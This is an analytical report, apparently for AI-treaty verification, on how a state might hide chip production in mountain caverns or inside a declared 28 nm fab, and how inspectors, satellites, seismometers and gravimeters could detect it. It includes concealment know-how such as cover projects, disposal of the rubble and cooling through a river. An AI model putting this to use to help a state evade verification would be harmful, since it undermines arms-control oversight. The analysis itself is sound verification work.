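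KAGRA, a Japanese gravitational-wave detector more than 200 m underground, gives some reason to think that a separate utility cavern with heavy doors would protect the scanners in either reference fab. KAGRA has to detect far smaller movements than a scanner does, although its machinery is much less powerful than a fab's. According to *Environmental Noise Challenges for the Einstein Telescope* (2026), its ventilation and cooling machines disturb the detector mainly through sound in the air, and the effect stays close to the utility stations. Little of their vibration travels far through the rock.

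Each blast near a working fab could ruin the wafers then in its scanners. Amberg had to protect a chapel near the cavern entrance at Sargans from strong vibration during construction. Typical limits for historic buildings are a few millimetres per second, which is hundreds of times the limit for a scanner's floor. A state that wanted to add caverns beside the small fab would therefore have to dig them before production starts or schedule the blasts around it.

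### Air in and heat out

The air that a fab recirculates through its ceiling filters can stay inside the cavern. But a fab also needs a smaller flow of fresh air to replace the exhaust from many machines, which carries acids, solvents or toxic gases and cannot return to the room. The fresh air and the exhaust both need a path to the surface.

Catania is a useful model for the small reference fab because it is almost the same size, with 3,500 m² of class 1 cleanroom and about 16,000 m² of working area. Vollmer reports that its fans recirculated 4.24 million cubic metres of air an hour and drew in 202,000 cubic metres of fresh air. Scaling these flows by cleanroom area, and taking the power figures for the reference fabs, gives the following estimates:

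| | Small reference fab | Large reference fab |
|---|---|---|
| Recirculated air | 1,350 m³/s | 5,000 m³/s |
| Fresh air in, and exhaust out | 64 m³/s | 240 m³/s |
| Diameter of each air shaft, at 10 m/s | 2.9 m | 5.5 m |
| Heat to remove | 10 MW | 50 MW |
| Cooling water, if it warms by 10 °C | 240 litres/s | 1,200 litres/s |
| Diameter of each water pipe, at 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.9 m |

The fresh-air figures could be wrong by a factor of two, because exhaust depends on the machines, and Catania's were older and handled smaller wafers. With double the flow, the small fab would need shafts about 4 m wide. Mines and road tunnels often have ventilation shafts of this size, so digging them is routine.

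Recirculation takes up space inside the cavern. If the air returned to the fans at 2.5 m per second, the small fab would need return passages totalling about 540 m² in area. Passages along both sides of a 160 m long cavern would each be 1.7 m wide. The cavern would need to be about 28 m wide instead of 25, or about 185 m long instead of 160. A modern fab could run on much less air than Catania, because it keeps its wafers in sealed boxes and needs the cleanest air only inside those boxes and the machines.

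Almost all the electricity a fab uses turns into heat, and the exhaust air would remove little of it. Warming 64 cubic metres of air per second by 10 °C takes about 0.8 MW, less than a tenth of the 10 MW of heat the small fab produces. Removing all of that heat by air would require a shaft about 10 m across. Two water pipes, each 40 cm wide, could remove the same amount because water holds far more heat than air by volume.

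The water then has to lose its heat somewhere. Cooling towers on the surface would evaporate about 350 cubic metres of water a day for the small fab and 1,800 for the large one. If the heat went into a river flowing at 10 cubic metres per second, the small fab would warm it by about a quarter of a degree and the large one by more than a degree. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a disused mine in Norway, is a precedent for cooling on this scale. It cools its servers with cold water from a fjord, and its owners advertise room for over 200 MW.

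The surrounding rock would barely cool the fab, because rock conducts heat poorly and the layer next to the cavern soon warms up. If the rock started at 14 °C and the small fab's main cavern were kept at 21 °C, the cavern's walls, floor and roof would absorb only about 30 kW after a year, or 0.3% of the fab's heat.

This also casts doubt on how far ESPROS's climate argument applies to a full fab. A steady 14 °C is valuable for a lightly used cleanroom that exchanges little air with the outside. According to Swissmem, De Coi expected the ESPROS plant to use as much energy as a village of 2,000 people. Vollmer compares Catania's supply of 22 megavolt-amperes (roughly, megawatts) to that of a town of 25,000. At the same rate per person, the planned ESPROS fab would have drawn around 2 MW, a fifth of what the small reference fab needs. A fab with 150 tools and a large exhaust flow, by contrast,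 constantly draws in outdoor air, whose temperature and humidity vary with the season. Heating the small reference fab's fresh air from −5 to 21 °C would take about 2 MW, although waste heat from the machines could supply it.

All these connections leave traces above ground. One of Swissmem's photographs shows a ventilation shaft at the foot of the Gonzen. An inspector who saw two 3 m openings could not tell from their size whether they served a fab, a mine or a military bunker, but could ask to sample the exhaust. The fluorine compounds that fabs use to etch wafers and clean machines would be hard to explain in a mine's exhaust.

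### Gases in a closed space

A fab stores gases that are dangerous in any building. Silane, used to deposit films of silicon and its compounds, usually catches fire as soon as it meets air. If it does not ignite at once, it can build up and explode. Air can burn once it contains about 1.4% silane, so a 10 kg leak could make more than 500 cubic metres of air flammable, enough to fill a gas room 10 m square and 5 m high. Fabs normally keep bulk silane outdoors for this reason, since a leak can disperse there and a blast can expand. In a cavern, the walls would confine the pressure and the tunnels would channel it.

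Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4 to 75%. It rises, so a leak would collect under an arched roof unless fans removed it. EUV scanners need a constant flow of hydrogen, which is one of the industry's largest uses of the gas. Both reference fabs would avoid this by using DUV scanners.

The most poisonous common fab gas is arsine, which supplies arsenic for ion implanters. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health rates 3 parts per million as immediately dangerous to life or health. If the small fab's main cavern were 22 m high, it would hold around 88,000 cubic metres of air. One kilogram of arsine spread evenly through that air would reach about 3.5 parts per million. In a real leak, the concentration would be much higher near the source and lower elsewhere.

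Surface fabs control these risks with double-walled pipes, ventilated cabinets and detectors that close the valves. Many also keep arsine below atmospheric pressure, so a crack lets air in before much gas gets out. All of this equipment would work underground.

Escape is harder from an underground fab than from an ordinary one, where workers can leave the building within a minute or two and find clean air outside. Walking out through a 500 m access tunnel at one metre per second would take more than eight minutes, possibly through smoke. An underground fab would therefore need a second way out with its own air supply, and sealed refuges for anyone who could not reach it. Amberg lists escape routes and ventilation among the things that needed detailed planning at Sargans.

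The International Building Code, a model that most US states adopt, requires the occupied levels of a chip fabrication area to be at or above the first storey above ground. An American company would need an exemption to build either reference fab in a cavern. The code also limits the walking distance to an exit in such buildings to 200 feet (61 m). Someone in the middle of a 160 m cavern with exits only at the ends would be 80 m from an exit, so the cavern would need a side exit to meet even the limit for surface fabs.

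These rules would not stop a state willing to exempt itself. ESPROS shows that not every country has an absolute ban, although its back-end work may need only small amounts of the most dangerous gases. Swissmem says only trained staff may enter ESPROS's two cleanrooms, because chipmaking uses highly toxic gases and acids. The rules are more useful as evidence of what an accident could do. A fab on the surface can lose weeks of production to a fire. Underground, the same fire could kill much of a workforce the state could not easily replace, and smoke would reach the scanners through the same passages as the air.

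### Large enough caverns

The Hong Kong Development Bureau (2017) calls cavern construction an established technology and cites examples such as a swimming hall in Finland and wine storage in France. The best-known wide cavern is the Olympic hall at Gjøvik in Norway, which hosted ice hockey at the 1994 Winter Games. It is about 61 m wide, 91 m long and 25 m high. Its floor of roughly 5,500 m² could hold the small reference fab's whole cleanroom, with space left for the return air.

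Few kinds of rock can support a roof that wide. A state would more likely choose a longer cavern about 25 m across. ESPROS had trouble with a much smaller one. According to Amberg, the geology was tricky and the rock above the cavern was thin in places.

Height is less of a problem. The subfab needs about 5 m, the slab and raised floor 1.5 m, the cleanroom 4 or 5 m, and the filters, fans and ducts above it another 6 or 7 m. The total is around 18 m, which is the height of the ESPROS cavern. But an arched roof is lower at the sides, so a cavern 25 m wide would need to be 20 to 25 m high in the middle. The main cavity at SNOLAB, a deep physics laboratory in Canada, is taller than that, at 35 m high and 22 m across, according to the *Snowmass 2021 Underground Facilities and Infrastructure Overview Topical Report* (2022).

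The scanners would fit too. An immersion scanner is roughly the size of a shipping container and arrives in crates that lorries and cargo aircraft can carry. It needs a smooth, level route and a hoist for assembly. A road tunnel about 5 m wide and high would be large enough.

For an underground fab, the access route matters more than the depth. *Supernova Detection at SNOLAB* (2024) describes a single vertical shaft as the only way into the laboratory, which is 2 km down in a working nickel mine. Large machines have to go down in pieces small enough for the hoist. This would be a serious handicap for a fab, which relies on precision optics and needs new parts every week. A mountain with a level entrance, as at Sargans, suits a fab much better than a deep mine.

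Engineers commonly leave at least a cavern's width of rock between neighbouring caverns, so the large reference fab's four cleanroom caverns would stretch across about 175 m. Wafers could travel between them in sealed boxes, on rails through short connecting tunnels. Each wafer's route would be longer, but this would not disrupt the process, because the trips would take minutes and most queue-time limits are hours.

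### Dust, damp and radon

Freshly cut rock sheds dust, but the SNOLAB laboratory controls it on the scale of a fab. The *Community Report from the 2025 SNOLAB Future Projects Workshop* (2025) puts the laboratory's cleanroom at 5,000 m², larger than the small reference fab's. Workers sprayed the walls with concrete, smoothed most of it by hand, and painted it to make it easy to clean.

*Evaluation of SNOLAB background mitigation procedures* (2023) describes the daily routine. Everyone takes a full shower and changes clothes before entering, and staff unwrap and clean all materials on the way in. Air pressure is highest in the cleanest rooms, so air flows from them towards the dirtier ones. The dirtiest is the materials entrance, called the Carwash.

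SNOLAB's class 2000 standard allows about 70,000 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre, twenty times as many as ISO class 5. Its physicists do not need cleaner air, so this figure does not show how clean an underground site could be. A fab would use far more filters and pass the air through them much more often. Swissmem's report suggests that filters may even have less dust to remove inside a quiet mountain. It says outdoor air around Sargans contains 100,000 or more dust particles per 30 litres, rising to 500,000 when the warm föhn wind blows, and that air underground contains far fewer. Fresh air would still come from outside, so only the air already in the cavern would be cleaner to begin with.

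Vapours are a more specific danger for a DUV fab, because even a few parts per billion of ammonia can spoil the photoresist. Fresh concrete gives off ammonia, and so do the residues of some explosives. Surface fabs also contain a lot of concrete, and they protect their scanners with chemical filters. A newly blasted cavern would need more of these filters, and perhaps several months of airing before the first wafers arrived.

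Water seeps through most rock. KAGRA needs pipes to collect moisture and the water that percolates from above, and *Environmental Noise Challenges for the Einstein Telescope* warns that water moving in such pipes can disturb a detector. A scanner is much less sensitive, but it needs dry surroundings with very steady temperature and humidity. Catania's cleanroom had to stay within a quarter of a degree of 21 °C and within 1.5 percentage points of 40% humidity. SNOLAB's conditions vary more, from 18 to 23 °C and from 30 to 50% humidity. A cavern fab would need a waterproof lining, drains and dehumidifiers, and pumps with backup power wherever the water could not drain out by gravity. Treated seepage could also supply some of the fab's water. SNOLAB runs a large plant to clean the water it receives from the mine.

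Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, matters less than it first appears. *Radon Daughter Plate-out Measurements at SNOLAB for Polyethylene and Copper* (2017) reports about 135 becquerels per cubic metre in the underground laboratory, compared with about 6 at the surface. Radon decays into metals that stick to surfaces, and one of them, lead-210, has a half-life of 22 years. Its decay products emit alpha particles, which can flip bits in a finished chip.

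But a fab ventilates much more than a laboratory does. Ordinary rock releases around 0.02 becquerels of radon per square metre each second, so the small fab's main cavern would give off about 320 becquerels a second even if its walls had no lining. Spread through 64 cubic metres of fresh air a second, this would add only 5 becquerels per cubic metre, about as much as outdoor air contains. The sealed boxes and repeated cleaning would further protect the wafers. Uranium-rich rock would release more radon, but the air could be treated. *Radon Mitigation for the SuperCDMS SNOLAB Dark Matter Experiment* (Street, Bunker and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter system that cut the radon in a small cleanroom in South Dakota more than a thousandfold.

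### The verdict for each reference fab

None of these constraints rules out putting the small reference fab underground. The low vibration in rock is a modest advantage, provided the pumps and chillers are in a separate cavern. The steady temperature is a smaller advantage, and the shielding from cosmic rays that Amberg mentions has no obvious value for making chips. Ventilation, drainage, chemical filters and escape tunnels cost money, but engineers already know how to build them. Gas safety is the most serious remaining problem because extra spending can reduce the risk of a disaster but not remove it.

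The large fab could also work underground, at least on paper. No single part of it exceeds what engineers have built underground, although no known fab has combined them. The main difficulty is the size of its connections to the surface. It needs five times as much power and cooling as the small fab and nearly four times as much fresh air, and it would lose much of the benefit of being underground if cooling towers or a warm outflow revealed the site. A state would also have to commit to about four main caverns before showing that its process worked in one. The small fab is therefore a much better candidate for an underground site, although its main cavern alone would require removing about 90,000 cubic metres of rock.

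## What excavation and construction would reveal

A state building a fab underground must first excavate the rock, which takes up about 50% more space once broken. ESPROS's main cavern measures 18 by 18 by 100 m, so digging it out meant removing 32,400 cubic metres of solid rock, or about 48,600 cubic metres of rubble. Hauling that away would take about 4,000 trips by a lorry that carries 12 cubic metres.

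Both reference fabs would need much more digging. The estimates below assume that the small fab's utility caverns are half the size of its main cavern, and that the large fab has as much utility space as cleanroom space. They also include two air shafts 100 m long and tunnels 5 m wide and high, totaling 1 km for the small fab and 2 km for the large one.

| Cubic metres | ESPROS main cavern | Small reference fab | Large reference fab |
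|---|---|---|---|
| Main caverns | 32,400 | 90,000 | 360,000 |
| Utility caverns | – | 45,000 | 360,000 |
| Tunnels | – | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Air shafts | – | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total solid rock | 32,400 | 161,000 | 775,000 |
| Rubble | 48,600 | 240,000 | 1.16 million |
| Lorry loads | 4,000 | 20,000 | 97,000 |

Piled 10 m deep, the small fab's rubble would cover 2.4 hectares, or more than three football pitches. The large fab's would cover nearly 12 hectares.

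### How long the digging takes

Crews usually dig through hard rock in rounds. They drill holes in the face, fill them with explosive, set it off, wait for the fumes to clear and load the rubble onto lorries. Then they bolt the new roof and spray it with concrete. In a small tunnel, each round moves the face forward 3 or 4 m, and crews average about 5 m a day. They can remove more rock per day in a cavern because its face is much wider. One team might take out 500 cubic metres of solid rock a day. That rate seems realistic, since the builders of the Olympic hall at Gjøvik removed about 140,000 cubic metres in less than a year.

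At these rates, a 500 m access tunnel would take about 100 days and the small fab's caverns another 270, so the digging would last about a year. Around 60 loaded lorries would leave the site every day during the main phase.

One team would need almost four years to dig the large fab's caverns. Four teams could finish in about fifteen months, including the access tunnel, but they would fill 250 lorries a day, or one every six minutes around the clock. Bad rock or flooding could slow the digging a lot in either case. Lining the caverns, building the cleanroom and installing the tools would then take at least another year and bring more traffic.

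### What satellites and seismometers would pick up

New roads, tunnel entrances and heaps of rubble are the easiest signs to see. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers 10 by 10 m, so the small fab's heap would fill about 240 pixels. Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud. Undisturbed desert looks dark in radar images, while walls, buildings and graded roads reflect radar strongly, so an analyst can find new construction by comparing images from different months.

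Radar can also measure whether the ground above a cavern has sunk. In radar interferometry, an analyst compares the phase of the echoes from two passes along nearly the same orbit. If the ground has dropped in between, the second echo travels slightly further and arrives out of step. Engineers estimate the greatest settlement above a tunnel as

s = V/2.5i

where V is the volume of ground lost for each metre of tunnel and i describes the width of the dip, usually about half the tunnel's depth. The small fab's main cavern has a cross-section of about 550 square metres. If the surrounding rock closed in by 0.1% of that and the cavern were 100 m down, the surface would sink by a little over 4 mm. The formula comes from tunnelling in soil, so this is only a rough guide for a mountain. Interferometry can measure a few millimetres when it has many images of bare, stable ground, but snow, trees and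 steep slopes could easily hide such a small change. *Deep Learning Framework for Detecting Ground Deformation in the Built Environment* (2020) applies machine learning to the search for movement in built-up areas, where soft ground also tends to sink more.

Seismometers can detect blasting. Excavating 500 cubic metres of rock takes roughly half a tonne of explosive. Fired all at once, that would register at about magnitude 2, and less with the short delays that crews normally put between holes. The global network that monitors for nuclear tests cannot reliably detect events that small, so a verifier would need seismometers within perhaps 100 km. Quarries set off blasts of this size every working day, but a long series under one mountain with no declared mine would be suspicious. Even then, Scher and Thiergart caution that geophysical methods may not distinguish one kind of underground construction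 from another.

Duckworth's *Counter Underground Facilities* describes an American network of ground sensors used to detect sound, vibration and electromagnetic signals from activity inside underground facilities. Such sensors have to be close to their target, as Citizendium's *Geophysical MASINT* (measurement and signature intelligence) notes, so they are more useful to inspectors than to spies.

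An inspector standing on the mountain could also detect the missing rock by measuring gravity. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), a study by the JASON group of US government science advisers, considered this method. The rock removed from the small fab's main cavern would have weighed about 240,000 tonnes. Its absence would weaken gravity 100 m away by about one part in six million. That is more than ten times the smallest change a good portable gravimeter can measure, although the inspector would have to correct carefully for the shape of the mountain. Instruments on aircraft are not sensitive enough to detect the change.

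Estimating the size of an underground site is harder than finding its entrance. Researchers at NNSS, the former US nuclear test site in Nevada, have tried combining several kinds of weak or distant measurements to estimate a facility's size. They describe their progress as "incremental".

### What stays visible afterwards

A state can remove the rubble, but a running fab will still need cooling, electricity and air. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling equipment as the main sign of a data centre in satellite images. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW and seldom stand next to small buildings. They cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size.

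The small reference fab, at 10 MW, is at that limit. However, the classifier was applied to ordinary buildings, and a row of cooling towers would stand out more on a bare hillside than beside a warehouse. Sending the heat into a river would avoid the need for towers. The small fab would warm the river too little to distinguish from natural changes in temperature. Even the large fab's warming could be hard to detect, because many thermal satellites have pixels about 100 m wide, and the river could be narrower than that.

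A new power line to a remote mountain would also need an explanation. Electricity use alone would reveal less because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, hundreds of data centres, as well as paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines, draw a steady 10 MW or more.

Ventilation shafts are small but permanent. In June 2025, American bombers dropped twelve of their heaviest conventional bombs on Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, leaving six craters over a ventilation shaft that led to the centrifuge hall. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* infers from this precision that the attackers knew a great deal about the plant and may have had its blueprints. Imagery alone might have shown an opening but not where it led.

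### Other reasons to dig

A verifier who finds a new tunnel has to consider what else it could be for. Excavating the small fab would produce about 430,000 tonnes of rock, as much as a mine moving a million tonnes a year digs out in about five months. A working mine would also account for explosives, lorries, ventilation and a few megawatts of power. But it should produce ore, and inspectors could compare what it sells with how much it digs.

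A quarry would be a poor cover story for tunnelling because most quarries are open pits, but excavated rock can be sold, just as quarry stone is. ESPROS sold its rock to builders. A state could do the same with 240,000 cubic metres of gravel, so the absence of a heap would not prove that nobody had been digging.

Of the possible cover projects, a hydroelectric scheme probably resembles an underground fab most closely. An underground power station often has a machine hall about 25 m wide and more than 100 m long, a second cavern for transformers, a road tunnel, heavy power lines and plenty of water for cooling. At a large scheme, one extra cavern would add only modestly to the excavation. The fab would need to be some distance from the turbines because their vibration could disturb a lithography scanner. Many contractors would also see the drawings, which would make the extra cavern harder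 to keep secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes inspecting declared data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms. Such inspections would also work well for hydroelectric caverns, because an extra tunnel is much easier to notice before builders line the walls and seal it off.

Building a metro would hide the rubble just as well. A station 200 m long, 20 m wide and 20 m deep requires digging out 80,000 cubic metres of ground, nearly as much as the small fab's main cavern. Citizendium describes a facility dug under a busy city as extremely hard to find during construction. Deliveries and a large power supply would also attract little notice there. The disadvantages are that trains shake the ground and that many people build and maintain a metro.

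A state could also call the site military and refuse to say more. It wouldn't have to produce ore, generate electricity or carry passengers to make this cover story believable, but the military label gives other countries a reason to keep watching.

### Fordow and the small reference fab

Fordow, near the city of Qom, is the closest precedent for a secret factory in a mountain. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) reconstructs its history from Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018. Iran planned to enrich enough uranium there for one or two nuclear weapons a year.

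| | Fordow as planned | Small reference fab |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | at least 80 m | flexible |
| Main hall | 250 × 13 m (3,250 m²) | 160 × 25 m (4,000 m²) |
| Main equipment | 3,000 centrifuges | 150 tools |
| Average power | about 0.3 MW | 10 MW |
| Main supplies per year | 1–3 tonnes of uranium compound | 500–1,000 tonnes of chemicals |
| Product per year | 45 kg of uranium compound | 500 kg of dies |

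The depth figure comes from CSIS. The power figure assumes about 100 watts per centrifuge, including supporting equipment. The supply figure is the amount of slightly enriched uranium needed for the planned output, allowing for different amounts left in the waste. Either the power or the supply figure could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the comparison much.

An underground chip fab and a uranium enrichment plant would look alike during excavation, because they have similar floor areas and both need road tunnels and somewhere to put the rubble. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is therefore useful evidence of how long a state might keep the purpose of such a site unclear.

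Iran's original schedule allowed two and a half years, from September 2001 to March 2004. Digging probably started in 2002. By June 2004, a commercial satellite image showed two covered tunnel entrances and a pile of earth. The Texas television station KVIA reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency has pictures of construction from as early as 2002.

Western governments could not tell from any of this what the site was for. Albright and colleagues report that four allied countries knew about it for years and called it an "enigma site" because they could not agree on its purpose. In late 2007, one of them grew more suspicious after seeing new work in satellite images. Another then added information that probably came from people with access to the project. The allies became confident that the site was an enrichment plant only in early 2009, after learning about centrifuge piping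 and measuring equipment inside. They announced it that September, about seven years after work began but before the plant had enriched any uranium.

The inspectors who arrived a month later found that the piping in one hall fitted Iran's declared purpose of making low-enriched uranium. In the other, workers were stripping out the pipes and cutting away more rock. By the second visit two weeks later, the pipes were gone. Several inspectors suspected that this second hall had been meant for weapon-grade uranium. A chip fab would be harder to disguise at such short notice, because its bulky scanners need careful dismantling.

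The comparison with Fordow no longer holds once the plants start operating. The small fab would draw around thirty times as much power, receive hundreds of times as much material, and emit exhaust constantly. Fordow could sit idle until Iran decided to use it, and then matter within a year. A fab must run test wafers for months before it works well and then keep running to accumulate chips, so it would be exposed to detection during its working years in a way that Fordow never was.

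Fordow also faced unusually close scrutiny, because several intelligence services were already looking for secret enrichment plants in Iran, a much smaller country than China. Seven years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a fab would stay secret elsewhere. A fab could be found sooner because it gives off more signs than an enrichment plant, or later because nobody may be looking at the right mountain.

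### The newer tunnels near Natanz

Satellites have improved since 2004, and outsiders can now follow tunnel construction closely, as they have at Pickaxe Mountain, 2 km south of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. In 2020, Iran announced an underground centrifuge assembly plant near Natanz. CSIS, a Washington think tank, combined six years of radar and optical images and found three phases of work. Heavy construction lasted until April 2024, and a quieter period followed. From January 2026, traffic rose on every road at the site while the amount of freshly exposed soil fell. Crews were paving roads, strengthening entrances and flattening or removing rubble. CSIS concluded that the work had probably moved from digging to building inside.

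This is a detailed account of the outside, but it leaves the main question open. Israel reportedly told the United States that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this, though the continuing construction made it doubt that the site was ready to enrich uranium. President Trump was no more certain in July 2026. "They may have, we don't have it on record," he said, as Sutherland and Cleary (2026) report in *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*

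Even the depth is uncertain. The James Martin Center, an American research centre on weapons proliferation, estimated it at 80 to 100 m from the size of the rubble heaps and other satellite data, according to an Associated Press report carried by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. CSIS objects that the heaps show only how much rock came out. A tunnel produces the same amount of rubble whether it runs up, down or straight ahead.

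The layout is similarly uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex*, which uses the mountain's Iranian name, estimates the floor space and suggests that the complex could hold a small undeclared enrichment plant. A similar estimate could rule out the large reference fab if too little rock had been removed, but it could not distinguish the small one from an ammunition store.

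This uncertainty has already complicated an agreement. In a June 2026 memorandum with the United States, Iran agreed to keep its nuclear programme as it was. CSIS confirmed that construction at Pickaxe Mountain was continuing rapidly, but without knowing the site's purpose, nobody could tell from the images whether the work was part of the nuclear programme. Iran's president had said in 2025 that satellite images were not enough and called for inspectors, while his government kept them out.

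A second site, near Behjatabad, is even better documented from its first weeks. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, according to which building started in December 2025 and a road appeared the next month. One tunnel was taking shape by April 2026 and another about two months later. In late November, images showed at least four active entrances, security checkpoints and what looked like an explosives store.

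One analyst thinks Behjatabad could be a missile base because its entrances resemble those of other bases. The institute says it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Analysts had good reason to look there because the site lies halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A tunnel in an ordinary mining district might get less attention.

Verifiers should keep satellite images taken before anyone suspects a site, because they can later show when digging began and where the entrances are. Such images helped disprove Iran's claim that construction at Fordow had begun only in 2007. But a cavern dug before an agreement, or an old mine with new equipment inside, may show little change once monitoring begins. Verifiers would then depend on detecting the site's power supply, cooling and deliveries, or on information from someone who had been inside.

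### A comparison with the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) also shows the difference between finding construction and finding a working site. It examines an underwater data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, which would draw 150 to 200 MW. Once running at a depth of about 35 m, the data centre would be hard to detect. In most coastal water, a current would spread the heat until the warming at the surface was smaller than natural variation. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km of the site to detect it, and the hum of its transformers would resemble that of ships and offshore wind farms.

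Construction would be much more visible. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables that a seabed data center needs. Monitors could track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to make the pressure vessels. Repairs would bring ships back repeatedly. Teague and colleagues cite an AI training run on 16,384 chips that was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. A seabed fab would be even less practical, because its tools need people and fresh supplies every week.

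Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground data centre or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building. They expect these to be easier to detect in operation but harder to notice during construction, since a state could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. This ranking seems reasonable, but it rests on a short discussion with no detection estimates for sites on land. Baker and Scher also gave input on the study, so its support for the earlier literature is less independent than its separate authorship suggests.

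The ranking applies only partly to a fab. A fab is harder than a data centre to supply through a tunnel, and its exhaust would be more distinctive if inspectors sampled it. The argument for a disguised building applies better. Teague and colleagues think such a building would present the lowest barrier of all, because equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments and workers could come and go without attracting attention. Using one for a fab would also avoid having to move 20,000 lorry loads of rock.

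## Hiding advanced production inside a declared mature-node fab

A declared mature-node fab already has most of what a state would otherwise have to build in secret, including low-vibration floors, clean air, pure water and most of the machines needed for advanced production. It can also draw tens of megawatts, vent fluorine compounds and receive tankers of acid without arousing suspicion. Satellites might expose a fab built inside a mountain, but they would reveal almost nothing here, so detection would depend on inspectors inside the building.

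The best mature-node fabs for hiding advanced production are those that make 28 or 40 nm chips on 300 mm wafers. Many others process 200 mm wafers, and fabs that make only chips of 65 nm and older don't need immersion scanners.

### The same machines, used more often

Some chipmaking equipment works at both old and new nodes. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls such tools "node-agnostic". US rules keep more than three dozen kinds of advanced-only tool out of all of China, but they restrict node-agnostic tools only for certain companies. The committee warns that other Chinese firms could pass node-agnostic tools on to a different fab, or use them to make more advanced chips than US officials realise.

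The immersion scanner is the most important example. The closest spacing of lines that it can print in one exposure is

p = 2k₁λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens accepts, and k₁ depends on how well the fab controls the process. Immersion scanners use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35. The theoretical minimum for k₁ is 0.25, and fabs rarely get below about 0.28, which gives a spacing of 80 nm. In a typical 28 nm process, the wires are at least 90 nm apart, so one exposure is enough. In TSMC's original 7 nm process, the wires can be 40 nm apart and the transistors' gates 57 nm apart. Their fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry the current, are only about 30 nm apart.

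A fab can get below 80 nm by splitting a pattern between several masks and printing the lines of one between the lines of another. It can also print the lines once, coat them with a thin film, and etch the film away everywhere except on their sides. Removing the original lines then leaves two thin lines in place of each one. Doing this twice gives four, which is enough for the fins. Both methods can use the same kind of scanner, but they need extra processing and more accurate alignment.

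Most of the other differences are also matters of degree. The figures below are typical values, and they vary between companies.

| | 28 nm | 7 nm, DUV only |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | flat | upright fins |
| Finest patterns | usually one immersion exposure | several exposures, or lines multiplied with thin films |
| Atomic-layer deposition | mainly the gate insulator | also patterning films, gate metals and liners |
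| Epitaxy | often for one of the two transistor types | both types, grown on the fins |
| Etching | moderately deep, narrow features | taller and narrower features, with less room for error |
| Inspection | mostly optical | more electron-beam inspection and many more alignment checks |
| Masks per chip design | about 40 | about 80 |
| Time on the line | about 7 weeks | about 14 weeks |

Atomic-layer deposition builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and epitaxy grows new crystal on top of existing crystal. A 28 nm fab usually has machines for both, but probably not enough of them or not the right versions. The times assume 1.2 days for each exposure and the steps around it, including waiting, so 40 exposures take 48 days and 80 take 96.

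The host might therefore have to add a few dozen machines to a cleanroom that already holds about a thousand, and it could also upgrade the ones it has. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP cites Financial Times reporting that Chinese fabs upgraded older ASML scanners using second-hand parts and outside engineers. The upgrades were good enough to sustain 7 nm production.

Huali Microelectronics, a Chinese company known for nodes of 28 nm and older, may already be moving to advanced chips. It is preparing a 7 nm line at its Shanghai fab, according to a Reuters story that the committee cites. The fab was not on the US trade blacklist, and the committee worries that it could have all the tools it needs before governments agree that it is advanced. Even if the machines are familiar, Huali would still have to find the right values for thousands of unfamiliar settings to make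 the process work, and engineers on a secret line would have fewer wafers to learn from.

### How much declared output would disappear

Suppose a fab starts 40,000 wafers per month at 28 nm, and its state wants it to start another 1,000 wafers per month at 7 nm, as many as the small reference fab. How much 28 nm production this would displace depends on which machines are the bottleneck. The table is based on an assumed ten immersion exposures per 28 nm wafer and forty per 7 nm wafer.

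| | 40,000 wafers at 28 nm | 1,000 wafers at 7 nm | 28 nm wafers displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 40,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 (2.5%) |
| Exposures of all kinds | 1.6 million | 80,000 | 2,000 (5%) |
| Immersion exposures | 400,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 (10%) |

If the immersion scanners were already fully used, the fab would have to cut its declared output by a tenth to make room for the secret work. But four scanners, each making 100,000 exposures a month, could handle the declared work, and a sensible manager would keep a fifth scanner as a spare. The spare could do all the secret exposures in less than half its time, so declared output might not fall at all, provided the fab also had enough of the other machines.

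Even a 10% drop in production would be weak evidence of cheating. SMIC reported using 68% of its capacity in early 2023 and more than 90% in mid-2025 because demand changed. A verifier who compared only production figures could easily mistake the effect of a secret line for weak demand.

### Fabs joined by a bridge

The closest known case is a pair of SMIC fab buildings connected by a bridge, only one of which is under US sanctions. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), the SemiAnalysis article that reported the connection, describes an automated overhead track that can carry wafers across the bridge. The unrestricted building could import nearly any tool except a few, such as EUV scanners. Wafers from the restricted building could then travel to those tools and back, so the tools would not need to be moved.

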